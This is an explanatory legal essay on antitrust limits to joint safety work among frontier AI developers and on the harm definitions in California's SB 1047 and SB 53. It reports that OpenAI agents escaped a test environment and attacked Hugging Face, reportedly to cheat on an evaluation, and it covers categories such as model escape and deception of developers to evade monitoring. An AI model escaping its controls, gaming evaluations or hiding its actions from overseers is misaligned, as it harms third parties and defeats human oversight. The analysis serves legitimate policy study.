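# Safety, catastrophic risk and safety protocols in frontier AI laws, and their use as limits on joint safety work

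## Antitrust law and joint safety work

Frontier AI laws regulate the developers of the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. California and New York each have one, and the European Union's AI Act contains similar rules. Each law defines a type of large-scale harm, such as mass deaths from a biological weapon made with a model's help, and requires developers to take and document precautions against it. These duties apply to each company separately. Some of the work might go better if competing developers did it together, but competition law (in the United States, antitrust law) limits what competitors may agree on. One way to set the bounds of joint work would be to borrow a safety law's definition of harm and allow competitors to cooperate only against that harm. Whether this could work depends on the definition's wording and the antitrust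 rules around it.

### Why rivals might work together, and why a lawyer would look twice

Joint safety work is research, testing, information sharing or agreements among competing AI developers that aim to reduce harm from AI. The usual argument for it starts with competitive pressure. A company that delays a model for another month of testing gives its rivals a month to gain ground, so each company has a reason to test less than all of them would like. Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* describes this as a collective-action problem. Knowledge about risks is also scattered among companies. A prompt that gets one company's model past its safeguards (a jailbreak) may work on other companies' models, and a company that tests its models only with its own methods keeps missing the problems those methods don't detect, as Felstead argued in *Enabling Frontier Lab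 Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025).

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their internal safety tests on the other's publicly released models (OpenAI, 2025). Anthropic's tests, described in *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* (Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025), covered flattery of the user, willingness to help with misuse, and the ability to undermine safety tests and human oversight, among other things. Testing products that anybody can buy raises few antitrust concerns. If the companies tested unreleased models, each would learn what the other was about to sell, and perhaps when. Felstead (2026), in *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations*, suggests that fear of regulators may be why the two kept to public models. That is a guess, and the usual wish to protect trade secrets would explain the choice just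 as well.

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry non-profit, runs a more regular exchange. Its members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. In March 2025 they signed an agreement to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and "capabilities of concern" in frontier AI, according to the Forum's *FMF Information Sharing*. Examples of such capabilities in the Forum's *Progress Update* are help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, offensive cyberattacks, and model autonomy. The difficulty for lawyers is that the same message can contain both safety and commercial information. For example, a company that warns its rivals that its new model can find and exploit software flaws by itself is also telling them about its next product.

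The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* records that members' lawyers helped define the scope of the exchange, and they seem to have kept it narrow. The Forum's director, Chris Meserole, testified that members had talked cautiously about how to identify distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the outputs of someone else's model to copy its abilities. Because of antitrust concerns, they had not talked about how to counter it.

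Developers could also make a pacing agreement, in which they would agree to delay or limit the training or release of models. Lawfare reports that Anthropic has said it would expect to slow down or pause if other developers near the frontier verifiably did the same. The purpose may be to allow time for safety research, but to a competition lawyer the agreement still looks like sellers agreeing to supply less, or to supply it later. *AI Pacing Agreements*, an October 2026 analysis by the law firm Holland & Knight, warns of this reading.

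It is hard to tell how much cooperation antitrust law prevents. Just Security's article treats legal fear as a central obstacle, but its writers gave input on a bill to remove that obstacle, and some of their evidence comes from off-the-record remarks by AI company employees. They also concede that commercial pressure and personal rivalry contribute. OpenAI's policy chief said in September 2026 that the company needed no antitrust waiver for its safety talks with Anthropic and Google DeepMind, according to Bloomberg reporting relayed in Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI, Anthropic And Google DeepMind Discuss AI Safety As Industry Faces Pressure*.

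### The antitrust rules

The main American rule on agreements between competitors is Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890, which outlaws "every contract, combination, or conspiracy in restraint of trade". The Supreme Court decided long ago that this covers only unreasonable restraints, as the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) explains in its guide to the antitrust laws. Read literally, the words would forbid an ordinary business partnership. The FTC and the Department of Justice are the two federal agencies that enforce the antitrust laws.

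Courts judge reasonableness in two main ways. They treat some agreements as unlawful per se, meaning that once a plaintiff proves the agreement, the court considers no justification for it. Agreements between competitors to fix prices, divide markets or rig bids fall into this category, and agreements to restrict output ordinarily do too. Most other agreements fall under the rule of reason, which, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Antitrust Law* (2025), requires a fact-specific inquiry into the defendant's market power and the agreement's effects on competition. The court weighs harm to competition against benefits to competition, such as a better or earlier product. A lower risk of disaster is not clearly a benefit to competition, and according to Just Security's article, public-safety justifications do not fare well even under this more forgiving test.

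Courts sometimes decline to apply the per se rule when they have little experience with a type of arrangement, or when competitors must agree on something for the product to exist. Sports teams are the standard example of the second case, because without common rules they would have no match to sell.

Section 1 also requires an agreement. Felstead applies this requirement to a scheme proposed by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett, in which developers stop work on a type of model after one such model fails a test for dangerous capabilities. The antitrust risk can depend on how the pause is arranged, even if the engineers do the same thing in each case. If each developer pauses on its own judgment, there is no agreement and little antitrust concern. If the developers sign a contract that obliges all of them to pause, they run a considerable risk of per se condemnation. They might instead each hire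 the same outside auditor and promise to stop when the auditor reports a failure at any of them. That could also act as a joint limit on output, although Felstead thinks that an independent auditor and objective tests would give the companies an argument for the rule of reason. If a law orders the pause, obeying it does not violate antitrust law.

The Sherman Act provides for fines of up to $100 million for a company, and up to $1 million and ten years in prison for an individual, though prosecutors typically reserve criminal charges for intentional and clear violations. Private lawsuits are the more common concern. Under Title 15 of the U.S. Code, anyone whose business or property suffers from an antitrust violation can recover "threefold the damages", plus costs and a reasonable attorney's fee. There are exceptions, such as the limit to actual damages that a federal statute on joint research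 ventures offers. State attorneys general can also sue, and most states have their own antitrust laws. A company's lawyer therefore has to consider more than what the federal agencies would tolerate.

Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union similarly prohibits agreements between companies that may affect trade between member states and have the object or effect of restricting competition. Its examples include agreements that "limit or control production, markets, technical development, or investment", and a pacing agreement between AI companies limits technical development. A prohibited agreement is automatically void. An agreement can escape the prohibition if it improves production or distribution or promotes technical or economic progress, gives consumers a fair share of the benefit, contains only restrictions that are necessary for its aim, and does not allow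 the companies to eliminate competition for a substantial part of the products.

### Borrowing a definition

A legal anchor is a definition in an existing statute that somebody borrows to specify which joint work competitors may do. Borrowing is attractive because the wording already exists, and the developers that the statute covers have to interpret it anyway to comply. The effect of the borrowed wording depends on where it is used.

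Congress could use the definitions in frontier AI laws to limit a statutory antitrust exemption. Under the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, companies do not violate the antitrust laws by sharing certain information about cyber threats for cybersecurity purposes, so the definition of those purposes limits the protection. A similar exemption for AI might protect developers who exchange test results to reduce "catastrophic risk", as California's SB 53 defines it. Courts would have to apply the exemption in customers' lawsuits as well as in government cases. Senators Adam Schiff and Jim Banks have proposed an exemption for AI security risks, though their bill contains its own list of risks.

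The Department of Justice and the FTC could use the terms in frontier AI laws to write guidance describing cooperation they do not expect to challenge. They issued a similar statement on cyber threats in 2014. It covered technical information such as threat signatures and defensive measures, and Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* cautions that it does not necessarily settle anything about the pace of AI development or the timing of releases. The agencies have room to issue new guidance because they withdrew their general guidelines on collaboration among competitors in December 2024 and, as ProMarket reports, opened an inquiry into updated ones in February 2026. They can write guidance without Congress, but it does not bind private plaintiffs or protect companies from claims under state law. The 2014 statement left enough doubt that Congress passed a law the following year.

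Companies could also act on their own and write the definition into the purpose clause of a joint venture's contract, limiting their work together to catastrophic risk. This option has the least legal force, because a contract between competitors cannot make an unlawful restraint lawful. But the clause can serve as evidence of the companies' intent, and their lawyers can check each meeting and shared file against it. PYMNTS's *Regulators Target the Fine Print Behind AI Power Plays* reports similar advice that companies should define the purpose at the start, tie every restriction to it, and review the restrictions regularly, since one that was defensible at launch may not remain so. Regulators will look at internal records as well as the contract, so the clause would not help much if the companies' conduct was careless.

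### The parts of a risk definition

The laws use different terms for the harm they address, and the terms are not interchangeable. Dividing each definition into five parts makes them easier to compare.

- Who acts. A person may do the harm with the model as a tool, or the model may do it without instruction. In July 2026, by Holland & Knight's account, about 1,200 AI agents escaped the closed environment of an OpenAI test, and hundreds of them attacked the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A definition limited to human misuse would leave out an event like this.
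- By what route the harm comes. The route might be a weapon, a cyberattack or a loss of human control over the model. Where the statute gives a closed list, harm by any other route falls outside it, however large.
- How large the harm must be. SB 53 draws the line at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident.
- What causal link the definition requires. A model can cause harm outright, contribute to it in a material way, or make it only slightly easier, and the wording decides which of these counts.
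- What the definition excludes. A common candidate is harm from information that people could have found without the model.

Suppose that a criminal group uses a model to write malware that shuts down a regional power grid for a week. People clearly carried out the attack, it was clearly a cyberattack, and hospitals and insurers will supply the figures for deaths and damage. The remaining two parts of the legal definition are harder to establish, because they depend on whether the group could have written the malware without the model and whether nearly identical code was already on a public forum. If the definition limited what developers may do together, the answers could determine whether they may run a joint project to prevent such an attack.

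Legislators wrote these definitions to impose duties on single companies. A definition that works well for a duty may fit badly as a permission.

The laws are recent, and one of them has already changed its central term:

- September 2024: Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed California's SB 1047, a bill against "critical harm".
- September 2025: Newsom signed SB 53, which uses "catastrophic risk" instead.
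- December 2025: Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act, whose first version used "critical harm".
- March 2026: New York amended the RAISE Act and adopted "catastrophic risk".
- August 2026: The European Commission gained the power to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models, including those on "systemic risk", the Act's term for large-scale risk from the most capable of them.

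## California's SB 1047: critical harm and safety protocols

SB 1047 was a bill by State Senator Scott Wiener that would have required developers of the largest AI models to take precautions against mass harm. It passed the California Senate 32–1 in May 2024 and the Assembly 48–15 that August (CalMatters, 2024). Governor Newsom vetoed it in September, so no court or agency applied its definitions. The first version of New York's RAISE Act nevertheless used both "critical harm" and "safety and security protocol".

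### The models it covered

The final text, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), applied to "covered models", which were models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations costing more than $100 million at average cloud prices. A company that gave a covered model further training (fine-tuning) could also become responsible for the result if the fine-tuning took at least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million. From 2027, a state agency could change the operation thresholds but not the cost thresholds.

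In June 2024 the most advanced models had used about a tenth of the computing power needed for the bill to cover them, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024). Legislators were therefore defining harms for models they thought nobody had built yet.

### Critical harm

SB 1047 listed four alternative categories of "critical harm". Each required that a covered model, or a copy or modified version of one, had "caused or materially enabled" the harm.

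- Weapons: mass casualties from the making or use of a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.
- Cyberattacks: mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from attacks on critical infrastructure. The model had to conduct the attacks or provide "precise instructions" for them.
- Autonomous conduct: mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from a model that acts with limited human oversight. The conduct had to result in death, great bodily injury, or damage to or loss of property. It also had to be something that would be a crime if a human did it, and the crime had to be one that requires intent, recklessness or gross negligence. Soliciting or assisting such a crime counted too.
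- Comparable harms: "other grave harms to public safety and security" as severe as those in the other limbs.

The bill set an exact threshold for monetary damage but did not say how many deaths or injuries make "mass casualties". The autonomy limb also did not explain how a court would decide that a machine had acted recklessly. The bill defined "critical infrastructure" as systems whose loss would have a debilitating effect in California, so a blackout in Texas would not have counted under the cyberattack limb unless California suffered badly as well. That is reasonable for a state law but makes the wording awkward to borrow for a national antitrust exemption.

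The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that supported the bill, called the $500 million threshold "remarkably high" and very hard to assess in preliminary testing, in comments reproduced in the Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024). A test can show whether a model can break into a utility's control system, but the cost of the resulting blackout depends on many things the test does not measure. The Institute wanted to remove the threshold and to count property damage from weapons as well as casualties. Legislators kept the $500 million threshold and added mass casualties as an alternative to it. Companies that tested their models together would have the same difficulty predicting damage from test results, which would make it hard to show that their project concerned a critical harm.

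The fourth category of critical harm covered other large harms comparable to those in the first three. If a terrorist group used a model to plan a bombing with ordinary explosives that killed hundreds of people, only this category could apply, because the weapon is not of a listed type, there is no cyberattack, and humans directed everything. A plant disease engineered with a model's help that destroyed a harvest might also qualify. Mass unemployment probably would not, because it is hard to describe as a harm to "public safety and security".

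An open-ended category of comparable harms suits a duty better than a permission. A developer that is unsure whether a harm is comparable can take the precaution anyway, and the public is safer. If the same words determined what competitors may do together, a cautious lawyer would advise against even useful projects when the harm was not clearly comparable, because a court might decide years later that it did not qualify and that the companies had no protection. Less cautious companies could cite the same words to justify almost any agreement, including collusion.

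### Causation and the exclusions

The bill did not define "materially enabled", but it listed three exclusions that narrow the phrase.

The first exception was for information that an ordinary person could reasonably obtain from public sources other than a covered model. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, a sponsor of the bill, illustrated "ordinary person" with an example in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*. If a model combined obscure but public virology papers into a method for making a bioweapon, the harm would still count, because only a specialist could have done the same.

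The second exclusion covered harms from a model combined with other software, if the model did not materially contribute to what the combination could do. The third covered harms that the developer's creation, storage, use or release of the model did not cause or materially enable. Calvin gives the example of a criminal who modifies a safe model into a dangerous one but could just as easily have built the dangerous one from scratch.

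In the earlier example of the malware attack on a power grid, a court would have to decide whether malware counts as "precise instructions" and whether an ordinary person could have found equivalent code online. Investigators can look for that code after an attack. Developers planning a joint project are in a worse position, because the purpose of the research is often to find out how much a model adds to public knowledge, and they would need that result to know whether they were allowed to do the research.

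### The protocol as a condition

SB 1047 defined a safety and security protocol as documented technical and organizational rules that a developer used to manage the risks of its covered models across their life cycle. The rules also had to state that compliance was "required in order to train, operate, possess, and provide external access to" those models.

The bill required the developer to publish its safety protocol, have it in place before training began, and appoint senior staff to ensure that employees and contractors followed it as written. The protocol had to describe the testing procedure and be specific enough for an outsider to check whether the company had complied. The public version could omit trade secrets and other sensitive material, but the state's Attorney General could demand the full text. From 2026, an independent auditor would have checked compliance every year.

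Before releasing the model or putting it to work internally, the developer also had to assess whether it could cause or materially enable a critical harm, keep records detailed enough for others to repeat its tests, and take reasonable care to implement safeguards. If an unreasonable risk of critical harm remained, the bill prohibited the developer from releasing the model, or from using it internally except for training, reasonable evaluation and compliance with the law. The exception for evaluation was not limited to particular evaluators, so it arguably allowed a rival to test an unreleased model.

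Reasonable care, the usual standard in American accident law, is the care a reasonable person would have taken in the same situation. The bill listed factors for judging it, none of them conclusive, including the quality of the protocol, how faithfully the developer had followed it, and whether it was "inferior, comparable, or superior" to the protocols of companies with similarly powerful models. This comparison would have given each developer a legal reason to learn what its rivals were doing. It could also have rewarded a bad agreement, since developers that all settled on the same weak protocol could each have called their own comparable, though the other factors would have limited that defence.

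The bill also required each developer to be able to promptly carry out a "full shutdown", which meant stopping the training of a covered model and the operation of all covered models and derivatives under the developer's control. Before shutting down, the developer had to consider whether critical infrastructure depended on the model. The protocol had to describe the conditions for a shutdown, which each developer set for itself. If developers agreed on common conditions instead, they would come much closer to a pacing agreement.

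An "artificial intelligence safety incident" was an event that demonstrably increased the risk of a critical harm, so a near miss could qualify. The event had to involve one of the following:

- a model acting autonomously, other than at a user's request
- theft, escape or unauthorized access affecting the model's weights, the numerical parameters that someone would need to run a copy
- a critical failure of technical or administrative controls
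- unauthorized use of a model to cause or materially enable critical harm

The bill would have given developers 72 hours to report an incident to the Attorney General. It did not require them to warn other developers, even if those developers' models might have the same weakness.

### How the definitions changed

The wording changed considerably between the April 2024 version and the final text. The June column below shows the bill with the Assembly privacy committee's amendments.

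| | April 2024 | June 2024 | August 2024 (final) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Central term | Hazardous capability | Critical harm | Critical harm |
| Causal link | Harm "significantly more difficult to cause" without a covered model | Caused or enabled | Caused or materially enabled |
| Autonomous conduct | Any violation of the Penal Code | Serious or violent felony | Crime requiring intent, recklessness or gross negligence |
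| Public information | No separate exclusion | Excluded if publicly accessible | Excluded if an ordinary person could reasonably obtain it elsewhere |
| Standard for the protocol | Reasonable assurance | Reasonable assurance | Reasonable care |

Early drafts let a developer exempt its own model from most of the duties if it concluded that it could "reasonably exclude the possibility" that the model had a hazardous capability or might come close to one. The drafters first called this conclusion a "positive safety determination" and, from April, a "limited duty exemption". The California Chamber of Commerce objected that developers had to make the determination before training, when there was no model to test. The Senate Judiciary Committee replied that the bill only required developers to determine whether they could rule out the danger. Most developers probably could not, but they could still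 train the model with safeguards in place.

The Assembly committee removed the exemption in June. It agreed that judging a model before it existed was confusing, and added that exempting some models made little sense when the bill assumed all models above the computing threshold were risky. The committee dropped the term "hazardous capability" at the same time because its definition and that of "critical harm" were circular. "Critical harm" was defined by reference to "hazardous capability", which meant the ability to enable one of the listed harms. The new wording was simpler, but the old term was closer to what a laboratory can measure, which would matter to companies deciding which tests they may run together.

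The committee also found that the phrase "significantly more difficult" excluded too much. For example, the bill might not have covered an autonomous robot that goes on a stabbing spree, because the robot's maker could just as easily have used a knife. The committee limited the exclusion to publicly accessible information, as Wiener and the sponsors had intended, but called this solution imperfect, partly because information online might have come from another advanced AI model. The final text partly addressed this by requiring that the information be available from a source other than a covered model.

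In August, the bill's standard changed from "reasonable assurance" to "reasonable care." Calvin said this was because models can behave in unexpected ways and developers cannot foresee every harm.

### Fair pricing and a forum for rivals

The April version contained two provisions about competition that were later removed. One required developers that sold access to covered models, and operators of large computing clusters, to publish a uniform price schedule. It also prohibited them from "unlawful discrimination or noncompetitive activity" in setting prices or granting access. Wiener wanted startups to have the same opportunities as larger companies. Economic Security California Action, another sponsor, argued that Amazon, Google and Microsoft controlled both cloud computing and large models and could favour some customers over others.

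The pricing rules were still in the bill when Foley & Lardner (2024), a law firm, summarised it in July. Wiener removed the uniform price schedule in August after startups and larger companies warned of unintended consequences. Calvin's overview does not specify those consequences. The final text has no rule on pricing or fair access.

The other provision, which directly concerned joint safety work, would have required a new state office, the Frontier Model Division, to set up confidential forums where developers could share their best risk management practices "for models with hazardous capabilities". The harm definition thus set the subject of these exchanges between rivals and gave them a limited legal basis. It gave participants no antitrust protection, however, because the forums had to operate "in a manner consistent with state and federal antitrust laws". The provision had been removed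 from the bill by June, and the Assembly committee's analysis gives no reason.

Under the final text, the bill's duties also did not relieve anyone of duties under other laws. If SB 1047 had taken effect, a developer could have argued in court that an agreement with its rivals served to prevent critical harm, but the bill would not have made the agreement lawful.

### The veto

Newsom (2024), in *SB 1047 Veto Message*, objected to the bill's choice of models, not to its list of critical harms. He agreed with Wiener that California should not wait for a catastrophe, and wrote that "safety protocols must be adopted". But he argued that covering only the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security, because smaller, specialized models might prove equally or more dangerous. He also complained that the bill ignored whether a system operated in a high-risk environment,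 made critical decisions or used sensitive data, and that it applied strict standards to even the most basic functions of a large system. He wanted rules based on empirical analysis of how AI systems and their capabilities were developing.

In a reply published by his office, Senator Wiener complained that the veto message faulted the bill both for doing too little and for going too far. He said the veto left developers of extremely powerful models under no binding restrictions from American policymakers, and that voluntary commitments were not enforceable. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz answered the message line by line in *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047*. He thought it made the bill sound more demanding than it was, since most of the required safeguards amounted to having a policy, disclosing it and following it. That fairly describes much of the protocol, but it understates the ban on releasing a model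 with an unreasonable risk of critical harm.

Newsom was right that the bill would have missed a dangerous model that was cheap to train. The state agency could have lowered the computing threshold, but only the legislature could have changed the $100 million cost test. The April version had also covered models expected to perform as well as one trained with 10^26 operations in 2024. The Senate committee found that clause unclear, and by June a cost test had replaced it. Newsom's point about deployment is weaker for the harms the bill listed. Someone who wants help with a pathogen can ask a general-purpose chatbot, and rules for hospitals or banks that use AI would not prevent that.

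After the veto, a state working group reported on how to regulate frontier models, and Wiener introduced a new bill, SB 53, in 2025. As the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* notes, the bill passed without SB 1047's full-shutdown requirement or pre-training duties.

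## California's SB 53: catastrophic risk and the frontier AI framework

SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, addressed the same subject as SB 1047 a year later but imposed lighter duties. It requires the largest developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risk and then to do what they published, but it does not prohibit anyone from releasing a dangerous model. A frontier model is a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, including later fine-tuning, and a frontier developer is anyone who has trained or begun to train one. A large frontier developer is one that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. Most of the duties apply to large frontier developers.

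Anthropic supported the bill, arguing in a letter reproduced in the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) that without the law, developers could face growing pressure to cut back their safety and disclosure programmes to compete. A common legal duty can relieve that pressure without an agreement between companies, so it avoids the antitrust problem. But the duty covers only what the statute requires, and much of that depends on the definition of catastrophic risk.

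### Applying the definition

AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an entry in a database of AI laws, reproduces the law's full text. Suppose a group with no trained chemists uses a frontier model to make a nerve agent and releases it in a railway station. A lawyer could work through the definition in this order.

The risk must come from a frontier developer's "development, storage, use, or deployment" of a frontier model. In the station case, the developer deployed the model to the public. "Storage" would apply if the group had stolen the weights, and "use" covers models that run only inside the company. Models below the computing threshold fall outside the definition, however dangerous they are. The Legislature acknowledged in its findings that smaller companies' models may pose significant catastrophic risk in the future and may need further legislation.

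The risk must also be "foreseeable and material", and the developer's act must "materially contribute" to the harm. SB 53 does not specify how likely the risk must be or how large the contribution must be. The committee linked the definition to "marginal risk", meaning risk beyond what society already accepts from older technology such as search engines. The model's contribution was probably material if it corrected a step that the group kept getting wrong, but trivial if it only translated the label on a bottle. The wording seems looser than SB 1047's "caused or materially enabled", because something can contribute to a harm without making it possible.

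The harm must also pass the threshold given earlier of more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in lost or damaged property. An attack that kills 40 people and seriously injures nobody else does not meet the casualty threshold. On the natural reading, deaths and serious injuries count together, so 40 deaths and 11 serious injuries would be enough. But the definition concerns a risk, which a developer has to judge in advance, and a developer could foresee that a nerve agent that would kill 40 people on a quiet Sunday might kill hundreds at rush hour.

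All of this harm must arise from "a single incident". Ten separate attacks that kill six people each therefore do not qualify, even though the total is sixty deaths. A July 2025 draft, described in the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's earlier *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), set the threshold at more than 100 people but added up the harm from a "single incident, scheme, or course of conduct". The final text halved the number and dropped "scheme, or course of conduct", so a court would probably count linked attacks separately. SB 53 does not define "incident", though. If a model stole $1,500 from each of a million bank accounts, the $1.5 billion loss would qualify only if the thefts counted as one incident.

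Section 22757.16 provides that "the loss of value of equity" does not count toward the threshold, although property can be tangible or intangible and would ordinarily include shares. A $1.2 billion fall in a company's share value would therefore not count, even if a cyberattack caused it. If the same attack also destroyed $300 million of equipment, only the $300 million would count. Theft of $1.2 billion from the company's accounts would pass the threshold. Lost business is harder to classify. A long blackout can prevent billions of dollars in sales, but it is not obvious that those sales are lost property.

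The incident must also involve a frontier model doing one of three things:

- providing "expert-level assistance" in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carrying out, with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision", a cyberattack or conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it
- evading the control of its developer or user

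The nerve agent attack fits the weapons route if the model gave expert-level help. The malware attack on a power grid described earlier fits none of the routes, even if hundreds of hospital patients die, because a criminal group directed it and SB 53 covers a cyberattack only when the model acts without meaningful human supervision. The July draft would have covered a model's capacity to "conduct or assist in a cyberattack". The change matters for joint safety work because developers have good reason to warn each other about criminals who use their models to write malware, and the enacted definition would not clearly cover such warnings.

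Some attacks fall between these cases. A criminal might give an AI agent a one-line instruction to attack a utility and leave it running overnight. The definition probably applies, because the criminal set the goal but did not supervise what the agent did. The definition probably would not apply if the criminal checked in every hour and chose the next target.

The short list of crimes leaves out arson and kidnapping, for example, although an arson that deliberately killed people could count as murder. The control route has no such list, so it could cover other kinds of harm if the model had escaped its developer's or user's control. SB 53 does not define "evading" or "control". Unlike SB 1047, it has no open category for comparable harms.

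The narrow routes do have an advantage for joint testing. The committee explained that each one represents a capability that used to require expert-level knowledge. Developers can test whether a model gives expert-level help with a pathogen or breaks out of a restricted environment. As under SB 1047, though, they would still have to argue that the capability could lead to a harm of the required size.

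Finally, the lawyer would check three exclusions. The exclusion for public information applies if the model's output is publicly accessible "in a substantially similar form" from a source other than a foundation model, the Act's term for a general-purpose AI model of any size. It would cover a recipe copied from a public website. Scattered papers that only a specialist could combine are probably not similar enough to a working set of instructions. A developer also could not rely on a rival's chatbot giving the same answer, because the public source cannot be a foundation model.

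Another exclusion covers lawful activity of the federal government, such as a military cyber operation that uses a frontier model. The last exclusion covers harm from a model combined with other software if the model did not materially contribute to the harm. This mostly repeats the causal requirement, but it helps a developer whose model performed a minor task in someone else's system.

### Problems with borrowing the term

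SB 53 defines "catastrophic risk" twice. The definition above is in the Business and Professions Code and refers to a "frontier model". The definition for the Act's whistleblower rules is in the Labor Code and is nearly the same, but refers to a "foundation model". A frontier developer's smaller models can therefore create a catastrophic risk under the whistleblower rules but not under the main definition. If two companies limited a joint venture to "catastrophic risk as defined in SB 53" without citing the section, it would be unclear whether they could test their smaller models together.

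The Act uses the terms "critical safety incident" and "public safety" but defines only the first, and it never defines "safety" on its own. Many people would count work on dangerous medical advice or chatbots that encourage self-harm as AI safety. Such work could concern deaths and still fall outside catastrophic risk, because the harm usually builds up across many conversations and does not involve one of the routes the Act lists. SB 53 therefore cannot support a general permission for "AI safety" cooperation without an added definition.

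Courts may also take a long time to clarify the terms, because only California's Attorney General can sue for the Act's civil penalties of up to $1 million per violation. Whistleblowers can bring their own cases, but under the Labor Code definition. The first serious test of a federal antitrust exemption that borrowed the wording might therefore be a customer's lawsuit for triple damages.

### The frontier AI framework

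A frontier AI framework is a set of "documented technical and organizational protocols to manage, assess, and mitigate catastrophic risks". Each large frontier developer must write one, publish it and comply with it. The framework must describe how the developer approaches ten subjects:

1. incorporating national standards, international standards and "industry-consensus best practices"
2. setting and assessing thresholds for capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk
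3. applying safeguards based on the results of those assessments
4. reviewing the assessments and safeguards when deciding whether to deploy a model or use it extensively inside the company
5. using third parties to assess catastrophic risks and the effectiveness of safeguards
6. updating the framework and deciding when a changed model needs new disclosures
7. protecting the weights of unreleased models against unauthorized changes or transfer
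8. identifying and responding to critical safety incidents
9. using internal governance to make sure that staff carry out these processes
10. managing catastrophic risk from internal use, including a model that gets around oversight

SB 53 lists the subjects a framework must cover but lets developers set the standards. For example, it does not define how much help with a biological weapon is too much, or what a developer must do when a model provides that much. Developers must review the framework at least once a year and publish any material change, with a justification, within 30 days. The July draft would have required independent audits from 2030, but the Legislature removed that requirement.

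A developer that breaks its own framework faces a civil penalty, which gives it a reason to avoid precise promises. The other provisions can also lead to disputes. Fortune (2026) reported in February that a watchdog group had accused OpenAI of violating SB 53 in connection with its GPT-5.3-Codex model. OpenAI said it believed it had complied, and the Attorney General's office would not confirm or deny an investigation.

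Two of the ten subjects imply that developers do not work entirely alone. An industry can have "consensus" practices only if its members work them out together, perhaps in a standards body or in a group such as the Frontier Model Forum. The reference to third parties implies that outsiders will sometimes examine a developer's models. Large frontier developers must also state, in the report that accompanies a new model, to what extent third-party evaluators took part in assessing its catastrophic risks. The text of SB 53 does not bar a competitor from being one of those evaluators.

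But SB 53 does not authorize developers to form a consensus or test each other's models. It contains no antitrust exemption and states that its duties do not relieve anyone of obligations under other laws. A company could cite the Act to show that meetings on best practices have a legitimate purpose, but not as permission to agree on prices, release dates or limits on development.

The duty to publish gives developers a safer way to learn from each other, because they can read their rivals' frameworks and copy better testing methods without exchanging confidential information. The published versions may omit trade secrets and sensitive security details, so they are less useful for learning about a specific jailbreak or an unreleased model's capabilities.

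If a developer promised in its framework to stop training when a model reached a certain capability, California could penalize it for continuing. If several developers agreed to make the same promise, each might argue that the law required it to stop. This argument would be weak, because SB 53 requires a company to follow its framework but lets the company choose what to promise and change that promise later.

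### Letting a rival test a model

Under SB 53, a developer "deploys" a frontier model when it makes the model available to a third party for use, modification, copying or combination with other software. The definition excludes giving a third party access "for the primary purpose of developing or evaluating" the model. This exclusion is not limited to universities, auditors or government institutes. If Anthropic gave OpenAI access to an unreleased model mainly for testing, Anthropic would not have deployed the model under the Act.

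A frontier developer must publish a transparency report by the time it deploys a new model. The report includes the model's release date and intended uses, and a large frontier developer must add summaries of its catastrophic risk assessments. Without the exclusion, a developer might have to publish this information before it could let an outsider test the model, which would discourage outside testing while the results could still change the model.

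The word "primary" allows some other use, as long as evaluation remains the main purpose. If OpenAI's engineers tested the model for a week and then used it for months to write their own software, Anthropic would struggle to argue that this was still the case. The same problem would arise if they used the model's outputs to train a competing model. A testing agreement could reduce this risk by limiting who has access, for how long and for which tests, and by requiring the tester to delete outputs it no longer needs.

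The rest of SB 53 continues to apply during the tests. The developer must follow its own framework, including its approach to protecting unreleased weights. If it later deploys the model, it may have to disclose how far the rival took part in the assessment. The exclusion does not affect antitrust law. The rival would still learn about an unreleased product, and the word "evaluation" in a California disclosure statute would not settle whether that exchange harms competition. SB 53 does avoid adding another obstacle, since it does not require the developer to publish before testing.

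### Critical safety incidents and the Hugging Face attack

Frontier developers must report a critical safety incident to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must notify an appropriate authority within 24 hours. Members of the public can also submit reports through the portal described in Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*.

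In July 2026, OpenAI agents escaped their test environment and attacked Hugging Face, reportedly to find information that would let them cheat on an internal evaluation (Fortune, 2026). Hugging Face described more than 17,000 automated actions in a matter of hours, KQED reported. It was not clear at first whether the models had taken any customer data. The public accounts do not describe any deaths or injuries.

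| Kind of critical safety incident | Application to the attack |
|---|---|
| Unauthorized access to, changes to or removal of a frontier model's weights, resulting in death or bodily injury | No reported death or injury |
| Harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialized | A serious breach, but no reported harm near the casualty or property threshold |
| Loss of control of a frontier model, causing death or bodily injury | Loss of control, but no reported death or injury |
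| A frontier model's use of deception against its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk | Possible, depending on what the agents hid from OpenAI |

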